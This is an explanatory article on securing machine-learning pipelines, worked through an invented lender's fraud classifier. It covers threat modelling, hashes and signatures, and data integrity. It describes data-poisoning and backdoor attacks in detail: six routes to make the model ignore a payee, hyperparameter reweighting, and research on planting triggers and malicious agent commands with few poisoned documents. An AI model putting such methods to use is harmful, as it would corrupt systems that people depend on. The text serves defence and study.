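# Securing machine learning pipelines: data governance, threat modelling and protecting hyperparameters from tampering

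## What is a machine learning pipeline, and what in it needs protecting?

A machine learning pipeline is the series of steps that turns data, code and settings into a working model, from collecting the data to producing a model that people or other programs can use. A model is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as an encoded sentence, and produces other numbers, which might represent a category or the next word. The output depends on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are adjustable numbers. A large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights by repeatedly correcting them using examples, so anyone who can alter the examples, the training code or the settings can change what the model does without editing the model directly.

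Practitioners divide the pipeline in different ways. *Visualizing Secure MLOps (MLSecOps)*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), counts nine stages, while RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* has four phases (design, develop, deploy, operate) and marks 11 of its 15 families of security controls as necessary in all four. The exact division matters less than the fact that every step produces an artefact, a file that the next step uses without verifying. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating these artefacts, includes datasets, algorithms, models, configurations and software frameworks among them, and argues that their integrity needs checking at every step.

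The example from here on is an invented lender. It downloads an open-weight language model, whose weights the developer has published for anyone to use. It then fine-tunes the model (trains it a little further) on messages from its own customers and text about fraud from the public web. The finished model sorts incoming fraud reports into urgent and routine. The lender serves it through an API, an interface that lets other programs send a message and receive a category.

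### The stages, and who can write to each

The lender starts by exporting customer messages and crawling the web for data. The artefact is a raw collection, ideally with a record of where each item came from and when it arrived. Data engineers can write to this collection. So can customers who send messages and anyone who can edit a page the crawler visits, though none of them has an account on the lender's systems. Someone who can change the collection software can also alter the data. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) point out in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that a change to a routing rule or a retry policy can alter a dataset's contents while the sources and the training code stay the same.

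The next stage is cleaning and labelling. Scripts remove duplicates and junk, and annotators label each message as urgent or routine. The labelled dataset has one part for training and another held back for testing. Data engineers and annotators write to it, and the annotators often work for a contractor. Whoever edits the labelling instructions also affects the dataset, since changing one sentence about what counts as urgent can flip thousands of labels.

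Then the lender picks a pretrained model and the software libraries to run it. The download usually contains the weights, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces that the model works on. The lender also keeps a list of software packages and their versions. Its engineers choose the packages, but the contents come from outsiders, namely the model's developer, the maintainers of each package and the platform that hosts the files. Cesarano and Monperrus found 4,664 direct dependencies in a reference set of 48 open-source AI projects, which pulled in 11,508 packages and came to roughly 392 million lines of code.

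A configuration file, often no more than a page of text, holds the hyperparameters (explained below). Data scientists and machine learning engineers write to it, and anyone else who can change the code repository or the command that launches the training job can too. A search program frequently writes to it as well, trying many combinations and keeping the one that scores best.

Training reads all of these artefacts and writes logs and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights). The account that runs the job and the machines' administrators can write to these files. Fine-tuning can produce a complete new set of weights or only an adapter, a small file of extra weights. Cesarano and Monperrus note that an adapter works properly only with the exact base model it came from, so the lender has to keep track of which base model each adapter needs.

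Evaluation runs the candidate model on the held-back messages and the lender's chosen safety tests, and produces a report. A release gate then compares the scores with set thresholds. Test engineers usually control both steps. The thresholds and the choice of tests are also artefacts, because someone who cannot access the model but can lower a threshold can still get a bad model released.

Release puts the approved model on the machines that answer requests. Machine learning engineers, infrastructure engineers and an automated deployment system all have write access at this stage. The served file may well differ from the one that passed evaluation, because engineers often store the weights at lower numerical precision to save memory. A routing rule can also send customers' requests to another version of the model without any change to a model file.

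OpenSSF's guide has a table showing which job roles work at each stage, with a security practitioner at every one. It is a sensible starting point for working out who has write access, but it has no row for the customers, web authors, outside package maintainers and automated accounts in the lender's pipeline. Many organisations also feed the logs of a deployed system into the next round of training, so a message that a customer sends the lender today may become training data for next year's model.

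### Weights, hyperparameters and gradient descent

Training nearly always means some form of gradient descent. The model answers a small batch of examples, and a formula, the loss, scores how wrong the answers were. Calculus then gives a slope for each weight: how fast the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. All the slopes together are the gradient. The training program moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and does this thousands or millions of times. One step looks like this:

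w_new = w_old − η × g

Here w stands for the weights, g for the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η (eta) for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)², so the best value is 3 and the slope is 2(w − 3). If the weight starts at 0 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.6, then to 1.08, and each step closes a fifth of the remaining gap. With the same data, code, loss and starting weight but a learning rate of 1.1, the weight jumps to 6.6, then to −1.32, and every step lands farther from 3 than the one before.

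In this example, training finds w, but someone set η beforehand. A hyperparameter is a setting like η that is fixed outside the learning process and shapes it. The training recipe is the full set of hyperparameters and procedural choices for a run. A weights file holds the result of the recipe but doesn't necessarily include any record of the recipe itself.

| Hyperparameter | What it sets |
|---|---|
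| Learning rate and schedule | The size of each step, and how that size changes over the run (a common schedule climbs briefly, then shrinks towards zero) |
| Batch size | How many examples the program averages over before each step |
| Weight decay | How strongly each step also pulls the weights towards zero, which discourages extreme values |
| Dropout | The share of the model's internal signals that the program switches off at random during training, so that the model cannot lean on any one of them |
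| Random seed | The starting point of the random number generator, and through it the initial values of new weights, the order of the examples and the signals that dropout removes |
| Privacy noise | In differentially private training, how much random noise the program adds to each step after capping the pull of any one example, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person |
| Drift penalty (usually "KL penalty") | In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own outputs, how much score it loses for moving away from the behaviour of the starting model |

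Some of these settings are safeguards. If the lender trains with privacy noise, a single number sets how much noise is added, and so how well its customers' messages are protected from anyone who tries to extract them from the model.

### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort what can go wrong into three categories, and *Security & Privacy*, a chapter of an online textbook on machine learning systems, uses the same three to define security for those systems.

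Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. An intruder who copies the lender's customer messages breaks it. A model can also break it without an intruder, because training can store passages of text in the weights. The textbook gives the example of a language model that is trained on medical transcripts and later repeats a patient's words through a public chatbot.

Integrity means that nothing changes without permission. Suppose someone at the labelling contractor marks every message that names a certain payee as routine. The model learns this rule and puts fraud involving that payee at the bottom of the queue. This is data poisoning, which means altering training data so that the model misbehaves. It also creates a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, here the payee's name.

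Availability means the system works when people need it. An attacker who deletes the lender's only good checkpoint, or floods the API with requests, leaves the fraud reports unsorted. Staff would probably notice that within the hour, but they might never notice the relabelled payee.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any size and computes a short fingerprint of it, called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a 256-bit digest, or 64 characters written out. *Secure Hash Standard* (Dang, 2015), the US federal specification published by the standards agency NIST, says that digests are used to detect whether a message has changed since its digest was computed. It calls these functions secure because it is computationally infeasible to find a message that matches a given digest, or two different messages that share one. Any change to the file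 will, with very high probability, change the digest. If the lender records its dataset's digest on Monday and computes it again before training on Friday, comparing the two will reveal even one altered label among a million.

The digest has to come from somewhere the attacker cannot reach, though, because someone who can replace the model on a download page can also replace the digest printed beside it. Digital signatures address this problem by using a pair of keys. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. Signing software computes the file's digest and combines it with the private key to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches both the file and the key. According to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, signatures detect unauthorised changes and authenticate the signer, and the recipient can show them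 to a third party as evidence of who signed. The recipient still needs a trustworthy way to learn whose public key it is.

Neither tool shows whether the file was good to begin with. If the lender hashes and signs a dataset that someone has already poisoned, every later check will pass.

### Why ordinary software security is not enough

Access control, code review, patching and signing all apply to a machine learning pipeline, and most recommendations in later sections are versions of them. But software security also relies on being able to read and rebuild an artefact, and both are difficult with trained weights.

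A reviewer can read the lines a programmer changes in a program, but can't check a fine-tuned model in the same way. Fine-tuning the lender's model slightly shifts millions or billions of numbers, nearly all for innocent reasons, and none of them can be read as an instruction to treat a particular payee as routine. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artefacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose behaviour a reader can work out from the contents, from trained artefacts, whose behaviour nobody can infer by inspection alone.

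That last claim is slightly too strong. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, compared fine-tuned models with their base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes, looking for words on which the weight changes acted unusually strongly. On two language models with a few hundred million weights each, this identified part of the trigger phrase in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, without running the suspect model. It failed completely against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to suppress the signal, and that attacker's backdoor still worked every time. Khilar makes no claim for models much above a billion weights. The method also needs a trusted base model, so the lender could use it to check its own fine-tuning, but not to find a backdoor that was already in the model it downloaded.

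*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year US intelligence research programme on hidden backdoors in models. Analysing a model's weights to detect backdoors worked best on smaller models when clean reference models were available, and was much less effective on large, complex models. Completely removing a known backdoor without harming the model's normal performance remains unsolved.

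*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that some kinds of model can contain backdoors that inspection cannot detect. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The firm runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can then tell the backdoored model from one trained honestly, even with access to the weights and training data. The proof covers two simple model types, neither of them a language model. Khilar adds that such results assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly, and that one who can only add bad examples to the fine-tuning data may have to leave more evidence. The proof is therefore more relevant to the model the lender downloads from a stranger than to the lender's own fine-tuning.

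With some care, a software team can make the same source code always compile to an identical file, so anyone can check for tampering by recompiling it and comparing hashes. Training a model seldom allows this check, because computers round the results of sums, and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of partial results in parallel, in an order that can vary from run to run. The differences are tiny, but training can magnify them. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which changing a single bit of the initial weights led to a vastly different final model.

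Even with identical random seeds, training results may differ between software releases and types of hardware, according to *Reproducibility* (2018), part of the documentation for the widely used training framework PyTorch. PyTorch has settings that force repeatable algorithms where these exist, but they often slow training. Cesarano and Monperrus call training "inherently non-reproducible", which is a fair description of current practice for a long run across many processors but goes too far for a small job on one fixed machine with those settings on.

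If the lender retrains its model and gets a different hash, it therefore cannot tell whether somebody tampered with the first run or the additions happened in another order. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that the record made during training is the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint was produced. If the lender did not record the dataset's hash, the configuration and the software versions at the time, it cannot recover them by retraining.

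## How is a pipeline threat-modelled, part by part and as a whole?

The lender can't find out what went into its model by retraining it, so it has to decide before training what to record, check and lock. Software teams usually make these decisions with a threat model, a structured account of what needs protecting, from whom, how an attacker could reach it and what blocks each route. Making one mostly involves drawing diagrams and asking questions, and people who know the pipeline but have no security training can do much of the work.

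### The method, step by step

1. Draw the data flows. A data-flow diagram has a shape for each outside party, each process and each store of data, with arrows for whatever moves between them. In the lender's diagram, customers, websites, the labelling contractor and the base model's developer stand at the edges. The crawler, the cleaning scripts, the training job and the API are processes, and the dataset, the configuration file and the checkpoint folder are stores. The drawing has to show what people really do. If annotators email corrected labels back in a spreadsheet, the spreadsheet goes on it.

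2. Mark the trust boundaries, the points where data or code passes between parties or systems that are not equally trusted. The crawler crosses one each time it fetches a page. Other boundaries run inside the company. According to OWASP's *Development-time threats*, part of a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, machine learning teams typically develop with real and sensitive data, where ordinary software teams can test with fake records. If the lender separates the training environment from the rest, it can also check incoming data there for poisoning that happened earlier.

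3. List the assets and the attackers. The assets are the pipeline's artefacts and the accounts that can write to them. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, describe an attacker by knowledge, capabilities and goal. A dishonest annotator knows the labelling instructions, can change labels but not code, and wants reports about an accomplice to go unread. A stranger with a customer account knows less and can only send messages.

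4. Ask what could go wrong at every arrow, process and store. A checklist such as STRIDE (below) helps.

5. Rank the answers. Many teams score likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. The scores are guesses and multiplying them doesn't make them any better, but arguing over whether something is a 2 or a 4 tends to bring out what colleagues know. Grosse and colleagues add that attackers act only when the gain exceeds the cost, so a cheap and clumsy route may deserve a higher rank than a brilliant one.

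6. Choose controls, give each one an owner, and write down what they leave open. Kressel, Perrella and colleagues (2025), in *SAFE-AI*, call the remainder residual risk, which an organisation has to accept, insure against or manage in some other way.

7. Repeat after every change to the diagram, such as a new data source, a new package or a new person with write access.

### STRIDE, applied to the training job

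STRIDE is a checklist that Microsoft engineers devised in the late 1990s, and its letters stand for six kinds of threat. Spoofing means pretending to be another person or program. Tampering is changing data or code without permission. Repudiation is being able to deny having done something because no record shows who did it. Information disclosure is letting someone read what they shouldn't, and denial of service is stopping a system from working. Elevation of privilege means gaining rights that nobody granted.

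Tampering, information disclosure and denial of service are attacks on integrity, confidentiality and availability. The other three concern identity, accountability and permission. Here are all six at the lender's training job:

| Threat | What could happen | A control |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | A program poses as the job scheduler and starts a run with its own settings | The job accepts orders only from an account that proves its identity with a key |
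| Tampering | Someone lowers the privacy noise in the configuration file after the review | The job compares the file's hash with the approved one before it starts |
| Repudiation | An engineer changes a setting through a shared account, and nobody can show who it was | Personal accounts, and a log that engineers cannot edit |
| Information disclosure | Someone reads the training recipe, or customers' messages, in the job's logs | Restricted logs, with messages stripped out |
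| Denial of service | Someone fills the disk, so the job cannot save checkpoints | Storage limits, and copies elsewhere |
| Elevation of privilege | A package that only needs to read text uses the job's rights to overwrite an approved model | The job can write to its own output folder and nowhere else |

STRIDE works less well for attacks that rely on the content of the training data. Suppose a customer sends a misleading message through the lender's web form. The customer uses their real identity, has permission to send messages and alters no files, and the training job reads exactly the data the lender intended. A reviewer can still call this tampering, but would probably have to think of the attack first and then find the category.

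### Microsoft's questions for reviewers

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) is Microsoft's supplement for this kind of problem. It mainly changes the trust boundary, by asking reviewers to assume that an attacker has already poisoned the training data and compromised its supplier. This brings the data stores and their host machines into the threat model.

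The first half of the guidance is mostly questions, because security engineers and data scientists seldom share skills and need a way to talk to each other. The most useful question for the lender may be the first: "If your data is poisoned or tampered with, how would you know?" Others cover who can contribute to the dataset, whether the team could trace a bad entry back to the moment it arrived, and whether it could return to an earlier model and retrain from there. For another, reviewers work out how they would attack their own data sources to harm a competitor. A data engineer at the lender might answer that the crawler saves pages without dates. In that case, nobody could tell which models had learned from a page that turned out to be bad.

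The second half lists 11 threats, with mitigations, a severity rating for most of them, and a "traditional parallel" from ordinary security. The parallel for targeted data poisoning is an intruder's hidden program on a company machine, and the parallel for a backdoored model from an outside trainer is a compromised software update. Some of the parallels are loose. The one for model stealing (copying a model by sending it queries and recording the answers) ends in a question mark in the original. The guidance treats working out whether someone's record was in the training data as a privacy issue that security reviewers only need to know about.

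Marshall and colleagues also say that attacking the ordinary software underneath a model is still easier than attacking the learning itself. Although that judgement dates from 2019, it gives the lender good reason not to rank an exotic attack on its weights above an unpatched server.

The guidance doesn't mention hyperparameters, though its parallel for targeted poisoning does refer to compromised "config data". A team that worked through every question would learn a lot about its data but might never ask who can change the learning rate.

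### The ATLAS catalogue

MITRE, a US non-profit that does government research, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its tactics are the attacker's aims, such as reconnaissance, and its techniques are the ways of achieving them. Kressel and colleagues, who work at MITRE, say the entries come from real attacks and from demonstrations by security researchers. The lender can go through the techniques one at a time and check whether each would work on the pipeline in its own diagram.

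Three entries apply directly to a training pipeline, and D3FEND, MITRE's companion catalogue of defences, reproduces all of them. D3FEND's *Poison Training Data* covers changes to the data or labels, whether the attacker makes them at a supplier or after breaking in. Its *Data* entry covers suppliers, specifically outside labelling services, which the lender uses. Its *Poison AI Model* entry lists editing the weights, training on poisoned data and further fine-tuning, and ends with "otherwise interfering with its training process". Hyperparameter tampering fits under that last phrase, but the definition doesn't mention it, so readers would have to think of it themselves.

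The catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques and 33 case studies for September 2025. A copy of the MITRE ATLAS (2026) data file lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques for the late May 2026 edition, though the later technique count may treat sub-techniques differently. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report that much of the recent work concerned language models and agents (AI systems that take actions on their own). Contributors included Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds.

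Since September 2025 each technique has carried a maturity label showing how strong the evidence for it is. "Feasible", for instance, means that researchers have made the technique work in a laboratory or academic setting. Cunningham and Dotter describe a filter that sorts the catalogue by these labels, which helps with ranking. The lender should use it with some care, because a poisoned dataset that nobody notices never becomes a case study. A technique may therefore have few recorded cases either because it is rare or because it succeeds without being noticed.

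ATLAS describes attacks, but the lender still has to choose controls. Kressel and colleagues link ATLAS threats to a standard US government list of security controls, separately for four parts of a system: the environment (networks, computers and storage), the software platform, the model and the data. The same control often needs different instructions for different parts. For example, access control on a dataset means deciding who may edit labels, while on a model it might mean deciding who may replace the served file.

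### The Berryville list

The most thorough component-by-component treatment is *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems* (McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues, 2020), from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. It divides a generic system into nine components and lists the risks at each: 13 for raw data, 8 for dataset assembly, 7 for the finished datasets, 11 for the learning algorithm, 7 for evaluation, 5 for inputs, 5 for the model, 6 for the inference algorithm (the program that runs the finished model) and 7 for outputs. It lists another 10 for the system as a whole. The paper gives the total as 78, but its list contains 79 risks. The totals differ because two different inference risks are both numbered 3, one of which is about hyperparameters.

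Unlike Microsoft's guidance, the Berryville analysis treats hyperparameters as a target. McGraw and colleagues call tuning them "somewhat of a black art subject to attacker influence", and warn about an attacker who alters, hides or introduces them. In a separate entry, they say that hard-to-detect changes to hyperparameters would make an ideal insider attack, and that settings are riskier when the model is very sensitive to them, especially if nobody has locked them. The inference entry covers settings used after training, such as sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a language model chooses words. Someone who changes these after evaluation controls the system's behaviour without touching the weights.

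McGraw and colleagues recommend choosing hyperparameters carefully, recording the reason for each value, locking them so that they can't change, and testing how sensitive the model is to each one. Their analysis includes no experiment showing how much damage an attacker could do by tampering with hyperparameters. Such tampering is not among their top ten risks, while data poisoning is second, and they think the learning algorithm presents far less risk than the data. The list was based on expert judgement in 2020 and is more useful as a set of prompts than as a ranking.

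In these documents, Microsoft's staff write about threats and trust boundaries, while the Berryville group prefers risks and attack surfaces. The threat-modelling specialist Adam Shostack compared the two in February 2020 in *Threat Model Thursday*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, and saw little value in arguing over the words.

### Why checking each component is not enough

The ten system-wide risks in the Berryville list include insiders, errors that spread when one program acts on another's output, and tampering with data as it moves between components. McGraw and colleagues group these risks separately because they emerge only between components or across the whole system. They also distinguish a risk from an attack, which may exploit several risks together.

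Feedback loops show the difficulty. The Berryville list has separate entries for them under raw data, inputs and outputs, and each entry is reasonable on its own. But suppose the lender trains next year's model on this year's sorted reports. If the current model wrongly marks a fraud report as routine and nobody corrects it, the next model learns from the wrong label. The team that owns the outputs sees one wrong answer, and the team that owns the data sees one more labelled message, so reviewing each part separately can miss the error passing from the outputs into the training data.

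Teams also tend to rely on each other's checks. Data engineers may tolerate some bad messages because they expect evaluation to expose a bad model, while evaluators assume the test messages are sound because data engineering supplied them. Both assumptions seem sensible when each component is reviewed separately, but an attacker who can write to the dataset before the lender splits it into training and test sets can defeat both.

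After going through the components, the lender also needs to pick one bad outcome and trace every route to it, starting from the attacker's first foothold.

### Six routes to one missed fraud

Suppose a criminal runs a scam in which victims pay a company called Alder Supplies. The victims will report the scam to the lender, and the criminal wants the model to sort those reports as routine so that a few days pass before anyone freezes the account. The victims write the reports, so any trigger has to be something they would naturally type, and the company's name is the obvious choice. The numbers that follow are invented.

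1. A bribed annotator marks urgent reports about Alder Supplies as routine.
2. The criminal opens dozens of customer accounts and sends 300 ordinary questions about payments to Alder Supplies. Honest annotators mark them routine, which is correct, and the model learns to associate the name with routine messages.
3. The criminal publishes a free base model with a backdoor for the name, and the lender downloads it. Fine-tuning doesn't remove the backdoor.
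4. A compromised software package changes labels in memory while the training job runs. The dataset on disk stays the same, so its hash still matches.
5. After evaluation, someone with an infrastructure account redirects requests to a different model.
6. The criminal has one customer account, and an accomplice has permission to edit the training configuration but can't touch the data, the code or the weights.

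The sixth route needs both footholds, and a component-by-component review would probably pass each of them. From the customer account, the criminal sends 12 ordinary questions about Alder Supplies, in a dataset of 200,000 messages. The accomplice could spoil a training run, but evaluation would catch a bad model. The configuration file also sets how often training draws from each source of messages, and the 12 questions came through a little-used chat window that supplied only 400. If the accomplice raises that source's weight from 1 to 100, the 12 messages go from 0.006% of training draws to about 0.5% (1,200 of 239,600), more than 80 times the original share, without anyone altering a message or a label. Ordinary test scores might hardly change, since few test messages mention the company.

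The lender is considering six controls:

- Double labelling. Annotators at two different firms label every message, and the lender's staff settle disagreements.
- A payee cap. The training set may contain at most 20 messages that name the same payee, which the lender assumes is too few to teach the model anything about that payee.
- Configuration approval. A second engineer approves each change to the training configuration, and the job refuses any other version.
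- A package lock. The job installs only package versions that the lender has reviewed, and checks their hashes.
- A name-swap test. Before release, a separate machine with its own software takes 100 held-back urgent reports and puts every payee on the lender's books into each of them. If changing only the name turns an urgent report into a routine one, the release stops.
- A signed release. The release gate signs the model and the routing rules that passed, and the serving machines refuse anything else.

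| Route | Controls that cut it |
|---|---|
| Bribed annotator | Double labelling; name-swap test |
| Many honest-looking messages | Payee cap; name-swap test |
| Backdoored base model | Name-swap test |
| Compromised package | Package lock; name-swap test |
| Redirected requests | Signed release |
| Customer account plus configuration access | Configuration approval; name-swap test |

The smallest set of controls that blocks every attack route is the name-swap test and the signed release. Only the name-swap test stops the backdoored base model, only the signed release stops the redirection, and together they block the other four routes. Mathematicians call this a minimum hitting set. The lender can find it by eye for six routes, but with hundreds it can be very hard to find in the worst case. Software can still find it for most lists of practical size.

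One control would be enough if it were at the end of the pipeline. The lender could have staff read every report as soon as it arrived, but then the lender wouldn't need the model.

Without the name-swap test, the lender could use all five remaining controls and still have no protection against the backdoored base model. Component reviews usually propose controls at the points of entry, but here the cheapest protection is a check placed after all five.

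The test is also practical to run. With 50,000 payees it needs 5 million classifications, which take under an hour and a half at a thousand a second. But the criminal could choose a company name that isn't in the lender's records yet, so the lender also has to test each new payee before the first payment goes through.

The smallest set of controls isn't necessarily the safest. OWASP gives the example of a fraud model with a backdoor that responds to a particular amount of money, and a test that swaps only names would miss it. If each control fails one time in five and the failures are independent, adding a second control to a route cuts the chance that it is open from 20% to 4%. That is the argument for also keeping double labelling, the payee cap, the package lock and configuration approval. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a single administrator's account might be able to switch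 off several controls.

Adding the test also changes the diagram, so the lender has to repeat the steps. The list of payees, the 100 reports and the pass mark are now assets, and someone who can delete one name from the list has a seventh route.

*Blog Posts*, from MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense (CTID), describe two tools for this kind of chain. Attack Flow joins the evidence from an incident into a connected sequence. The Fight Fraud Framework catalogues fraudsters' methods and could help the lender decide which scams to use as its bad outcomes.

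### How much access do attackers really have?

Each route above assumes that someone can write to some part of the pipeline. Academic papers on attacks make similar assumptions, which Grosse and colleagues checked against practice. From April to July 2023, they surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 201 of whom answered every question. They asked whether outsiders could access the training data, the model, its inputs and its outputs.

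Of the respondents, 6.6% said outsiders could access the training data and 71.6% said they could not. A backdoor attack normally requires access to both the training data and the deployed model's inputs, and only 4.7% reported that outsiders had both. The most common arrangement, at 32.8%, let outsiders send queries and see the answers. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access at all.

Attack papers tend to assume that the attacker can alter a large share of the training data. In an existing literature review cited by Grosse and colleagues, 13 of 16 poisoning papers altered between 10% and 30% of the training data, and the other three altered more. Of 32 backdoor papers, 20 altered 10% to 30% and 12 altered less. As a rough guide to what an outsider could alter, Grosse and colleagues asked their survey respondents how much of their training data came from public sources. Respondents tended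 to use either a lot of public data or none, and the 10–30% range that researchers had studied most was the least common.

The survey's other results suggest that poisoning is a threat outside the laboratory too. Among respondents whose training data was closed to outsiders, about one in six still got more than half of it from public sources, and an attacker can change a public page without reaching the company's copy. Almost half of all respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models from third parties, as the lender does, and an attacker who has already backdoored such a model needs no access to the training data. An attack in a paper is less realistic if it assumes too much, but versions that need a smaller share of the data are more worrying, because they work on every pipeline that exposes at least that share. By the survey's estimates, an attack that needs 5% of the data would reach 40.6% of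 respondents' systems.

Query limits showed the same all-or-nothing pattern. Of the respondents, 36.5% allowed outsiders no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed any number. Only 4.8% allowed 100 to 1,000, the range that most of the surveyed attacks on a deployed model's inputs require. A lender that limits customers to a few dozen queries a day is therefore outside the conditions many of these papers tested, but that doesn't prove it is safe.

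The survey has important limits for the lender. It relied on what respondents knew and said about their own systems. Most of their companies had headquarters in Europe or North America, and only 4.8% were in finance and insurance. The percentages above describe access by third parties, so the lender can learn little from them about employees or contractors with legitimate accounts, on whom three of its six routes depend. The answers are from 2023, and Grosse and colleagues call them a momentary picture.

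An earlier survey of 139 practitioners, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, 2022), found that some had encountered real cases of poisoning and of evasion, which means crafting an input that a finished model gets wrong. The paper also cites a study of 83 practitioners whose awareness of security was low overall. None of these figures shows whether teams that write threat models suffer fewer attacks.

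### Out-of-date models and paperwork

A common complaint about threat models is that a team draws one up for an audit, files it and changes the pipeline the following week. This is partly fair, and published guidance goes out of date too. Microsoft describes its guidance and the companion papers as living documents, but the text dates from November 2019, before most companies had a language model to fine-tune. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML) had to produce a new analysis for large language models in January 2024, four years after its first. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, so a review based on last autumn's edition misses several updates.

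The length of a risk list adds to the problem. McGraw and colleagues admit that theirs is "somewhat dauntingly large", and a tired team can tick off all 78 items without thinking about any of them. Thoughtworks (2026), a software consultancy, recommends that clients assess ATLAS partly because, in its experience, teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a checkbox exercise. A shared vocabulary may help teams discuss risks, but they can just as easily use it as another checklist.

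Grosse and colleagues found that respondents who knew more about security, or about AI security in particular, did not give outsiders measurably less access to their data or models. The researchers ran 56 comparisons and used a strict threshold for each, so they could have missed a modest effect. Respondents with more general AI experience did take less data from public sources. Perhaps access depends mostly on what the business needs, and the person who understands the risk isn't the one who decides.

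A better reply to the complaint is to test the threat model regularly against the pipeline. The lender can keep it in the same repository as the pipeline's code. Each night a script lists the accounts that can write to the dataset, the configuration file and the model store, and compares them with the accounts in the threat model. If someone adds a setting to the configuration file that the threat model doesn't mention, the training job won't start. Once a month an engineer submits an unapproved configuration to check that the job refuses it. Cunningham and Dotter describe early work on ready-made exercises like these, but the first scenarios involve malicious instructions to company chatbots, so for now the lender would have to write its own tests for the training pipeline.

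Scripts like these catch drift, such as a contractor's account that stayed open after the contract ended. They would not have found the criminal with 12 messages and an accomplice, because both permissions were on the approved list. People have to trace the routes again, ideally when the lender adds a data source or gives someone new access to the configuration.

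## How is training data protected from tampering?

The criminal in the lender's sixth route needed only 12 customer messages. That number is invented, but researchers have planted backdoors in real models with a few hundred documents among millions. Nobody can read enough of a large dataset to find so few, so most of the protection comes from controlling who can add data and recording who added what.

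### The 250-document experiment

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, asked whether an attacker needs to control a fixed share of a model's training data or just a fixed number of documents. The study was a joint project of Anthropic (maker of the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Earlier work had assumed a share, such as 0.1%. Developers train larger models on more text, so poisoning a fixed share soon becomes implausible. For the largest model in this study, it would have meant about 155,000 poisoned documents.

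The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights, using about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight. They made each poisoned document by taking up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then adding a trigger (the word SUDO in angle brackets) followed by 400 to 900 tokens picked at random. A model trained on such documents should write normally until the trigger appears, and then produce gibberish.

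They mixed 100, 250 or 500 of these documents into the training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. They gave each model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity (unpredictability) of the text it wrote next. A rise of 50 already meant visibly worse writing.

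With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, which made little difference to the attack. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

The pattern also held for fine-tuning, which the lender does. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

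A large limitation of the headline result is that the planted behaviour was only gibberish in response to a strange word, which is mostly a nuisance. The researchers chose it because they could measure it without any further training. Anthropic says it is not yet known whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour, and that earlier work found it harder to plant insecure code or bypass safety training. The study also did not test whether a backdoor from pretraining (the first and longest stage of training, on general text) survives the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant.

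### More harmful behaviour has needed more poison

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the effects of poisoned pretraining data survive later training. When they poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after the later training. The attack that makes a model produce gibberish survived even when they poisoned only 0.001%.

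Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, then used clean data to turn each into an agent whose output a computer runs as commands. Poison in the pretraining data taught the models to download and run a script from the attacker's website when they encountered a trigger. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so someone at that company would set it off just by asking for help with an ordinary file.

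At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries for 92.7% of test requests, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. Ordinary tests did not reveal the poisoning, because the poisoned models scored about as well as clean ones and never produced the command on a standard set of harmless requests.

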